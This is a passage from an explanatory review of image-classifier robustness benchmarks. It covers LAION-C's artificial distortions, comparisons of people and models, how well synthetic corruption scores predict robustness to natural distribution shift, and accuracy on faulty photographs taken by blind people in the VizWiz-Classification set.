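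The ranking of models also changes from one LAION-C distortion to another. Among the networks with published scores for each distortion, BEiTv2-L ranks second on Stickers, behind EVA-G, but it gets 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing. Its average of 47.7% is a poor guide to its accuracy on either distortion.

### Whether LAION-C is new and solvable

Li and colleagues checked whether LAION-C differs from web images by comparing features from a CLIP network using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The FID compares the average and spread of the features in two image collections, and a larger value means they differ more. The FID was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

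This is good evidence that the new distortions are less typical of the web, but it doesn't show that they are absent from it. The FID compares whole collections, so it can miss a few similar images, and the experiment with impulse noise showed that a few in the training data can be enough to help a model. A public tool for making glitched pictures inspired the Glitched distortion, so some web-trained models were probably trained on similar images.

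Low scores on LAION-C are weaker evidence that its distortions are novel, because a distortion can also be difficult if it destroys most of the image. Li and colleagues tested whether the images were still classifiable by further training ViT-H on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, and reached about 90% or more on the other four. Most of the distorted images therefore keep enough information for a network to classify them, although that information may come from the background rather than the object.

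The same experiment shows how quickly training can spoil the benchmark as a test of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen people classified 11,400 distorted images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Short viewing time is a less likely explanation for their errors than in the study by Shen and colleagues, where images appeared for 200 milliseconds.

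The best models match or beat the best people on most distortions, whereas people were far ahead in the studies of 2017 and 2018. But the size of the overall lead depends heavily on the choice of distortions. On Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, EVA-G averages 57.7% and the best people 64.0%, so a benchmark with only these three would have put people ahead. On the other three, EVA-G averages 77.2% and the best people 46.5%.

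The human figures also come from small groups of about six people per distortion, because each person saw only two of the six distortions. The "best person" is the highest scorer on each distortion separately. Picking the highest of about six scores favours people slightly, which makes the models' large leads on the last three distortions more convincing.

The models may outperform people partly by using information that people ignore. The strongest Stickers setting covers about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that some networks recognise the remaining background instead. A network that identifies a fish by the water around it could fail on a fish on a kitchen table. As in the study by Xu and colleagues, people and models tended to fail on different images.

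### What artificial distortions say about deployment

LAION-C uses artificial corruptions, such as turning a photograph into a mosaic of other photographs. No ordinary camera fault does this, so a buyer might reasonably dismiss the benchmark. But Li and colleagues argue that a web collection probably contains every realistic corruption already, so only an artificial one can show how a model handles something new.

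This is a good reason to use LAION-C in research on generalisation, but a weaker one for choosing a product. People using a model trained on web images that include rain and blur have little reason to prefer one that does worse in rain and better on stickers. Someone worried about unforeseen faults has more reason to look at LAION-C, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether its scores predict accuracy on unfamiliar *real* faults. The ImageNet-C-bar results suggest caution, since robustness to one unusual corruption often doesn't carry over to another.

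The choice of distortions may also exaggerate the weakness of current models. Li and colleagues left simpler distortions out of LAION-C after early tests showed that models handled them well. ImageNet-A is a more extreme case, a set of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. According to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. LAION-C should be less affected because Li and colleagues selected whole distortions instead of individual images, but newer models may still improve on it faster than they improve in practice.

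### From synthetic corruptions to natural changes

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models to see whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to unaltered images from other sources. These sources include ImageNetV2, photos of household objects in unusual settings, and video frames.

For models with ordinary training, accuracy on the original ImageNet photographs (clean accuracy) predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($R^2$ rounds to 1.00). Models with higher clean accuracy also tend to do better on ImageNet-C. A model that ranks well on ImageNet-C will therefore usually do well on new photographs, but so would a model chosen by clean accuracy alone. To find out whether corruption tests add information beyond clean accuracy, Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy beyond what is usual for models with the same clean accuracy.

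Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in the latter. Several models were unusually robust to corruptions but showed no advantage on ImageNetV2.

Two things help explain the low correlation. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, so better recognition in fog is unlikely to help with them. There was also little variation to predict. Even a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes, which had the best result among the more accurate models, was only 2.1 points above the usual line. The low correlation is strong evidence against treating a corruption score as a *general* measure of robustness, but weak evidence about performance on photographs with real blur or noise.

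Some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, had higher correlations with the natural changes. However, networks trained on either of these two gained little effective robustness on the new photographs, so a higher correlation does not mean that training on a corruption will help.

On video frames, adversarially trained networks had more effective robustness than expected, averaging 6.7 points on one set. But they were less accurate than the corresponding networks without this training, by 8.5 points on average for ResNet-50s, so a user would still be better off with the ordinary network.

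Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues were more hopeful in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), which introduced DeepAugment. They found that its synthetic alterations helped on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings and other renditions. Taori and colleagues confirmed a large effect, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for DeepAugment combined with AugMix. Some models trained on extra data did better, with up to 29.1 points.

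The two findings are compatible if the benefit depends on the kind of change. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over when a network represents a synthetic change and a natural one similarly. DeepAugment distorts textures and colours, which also differ between a photograph and a painting, whereas ImageNetV2 doesn't differ from ImageNet in any such obvious way. This explanation is plausible, but Mintun and colleagues didn't test it by measuring the distances between the synthetic and natural sets.

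### Photographs taken by blind people

A more direct test uses photographs with real faults. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari's *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* describes VizWiz-Classification, which contains 8,900 photographs that blind people took with their phones to find out what was in front of them. The photographers couldn't check the focus or framing, so many of the images have unintentional faults.

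Three crowdworkers labelled each photograph, and the final set covers 200 ImageNet classes. More than a third of the images have several labels, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of them. Earlier crowdworkers had recorded quality faults for 7,147 of the images. The table shows how much lower accuracy was on faulty photographs than on clean ones, estimated from a line fitted to the results of 100 models.

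| Fault | Images | Loss of accuracy | Similar types in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 7.5 points | none |
| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 points | the blur types |
| Rotation | 1,112 | 14.6 points | none |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 points | brightness |
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 points | noise, in part |
| Obscured object | 169 | 17.5 points | none |

Nearly three-quarters of the 5,193 faulty images have poor framing, which ImageNet-C leaves out. Obscured objects reduce accuracy the most, although few images have them. A thumb over the lens hides part of an object much as LAION-C's Stickers distortion does, so at least that part of LAION-C resembles a fault found in real photographs.

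The loss from real faults is harder to isolate than the loss on ImageNet-C, because a faulty photograph has no clean version to compare it with. For example, dark photographs may show different objects from bright ones. Judging by the counts, at least 1,995 photographs are also in both the "clean" and the faulty group, presumably because some crowdworkers noticed a fault and others didn't. This overlap probably makes the overall gap of 10.3 points between the groups too small.

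Image quality explains only part of the drop from ImageNet. Accuracy is about 42 points lower on the faulty VizWiz photographs than on ImageNet, and roughly three-quarters of that drop (about 32 points) remains on the photographs that crowdworkers marked as free of faults. The objects may appear from unusual angles or in more cluttered scenes, and a corruption benchmark can't measure either problem.

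Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari then compared 90 models on ImageNet-C and on the faulty photographs. A model that scored ten points higher on ImageNet-C typically scored 5.6 points higher on the real faults. For blur alone, ten points on the synthetic images corresponded to 4.2 on the real ones, and for brightness to 6.9. A better score on ImageNet-C therefore predicts better accuracy on real faulty photographs, but the gain is only about half as large.

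They suspect that developers have tuned their methods too closely to ImageNet-C. Another explanation is that the faults differ, since a method that helps with fog and noise can't be expected to correct poor framing.

The 60 models with robustness training, such as augmentation, were on average 0.2 points below the line that predicts accuracy on the faulty photographs from ImageNet-C accuracy. Models trained on more data were 4.6 points above it. When the researchers instead predicted accuracy on all the VizWiz photographs from ImageNet accuracy, the robustness-trained models were 0.1 points above the line and ordinary models were 1.3 points below. Robustness training may therefore bring a small benefit of about 1.4 points for a given clean accuracy, although these averages have no error bars.

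The advantage of extra data almost disappeared when clean VizWiz photographs were compared with faulty ones, where models trained with it were only 0.1 points above the line. Extra data seems to help with blind people's photographs in general, without reducing the further drop in accuracy from blur or bad framing. The most accurate of the 100 models, VOLO-D5, was a transformer trained without extra data. It classified 59.7% of the clean photographs and 51.8% of the faulty ones correctly.
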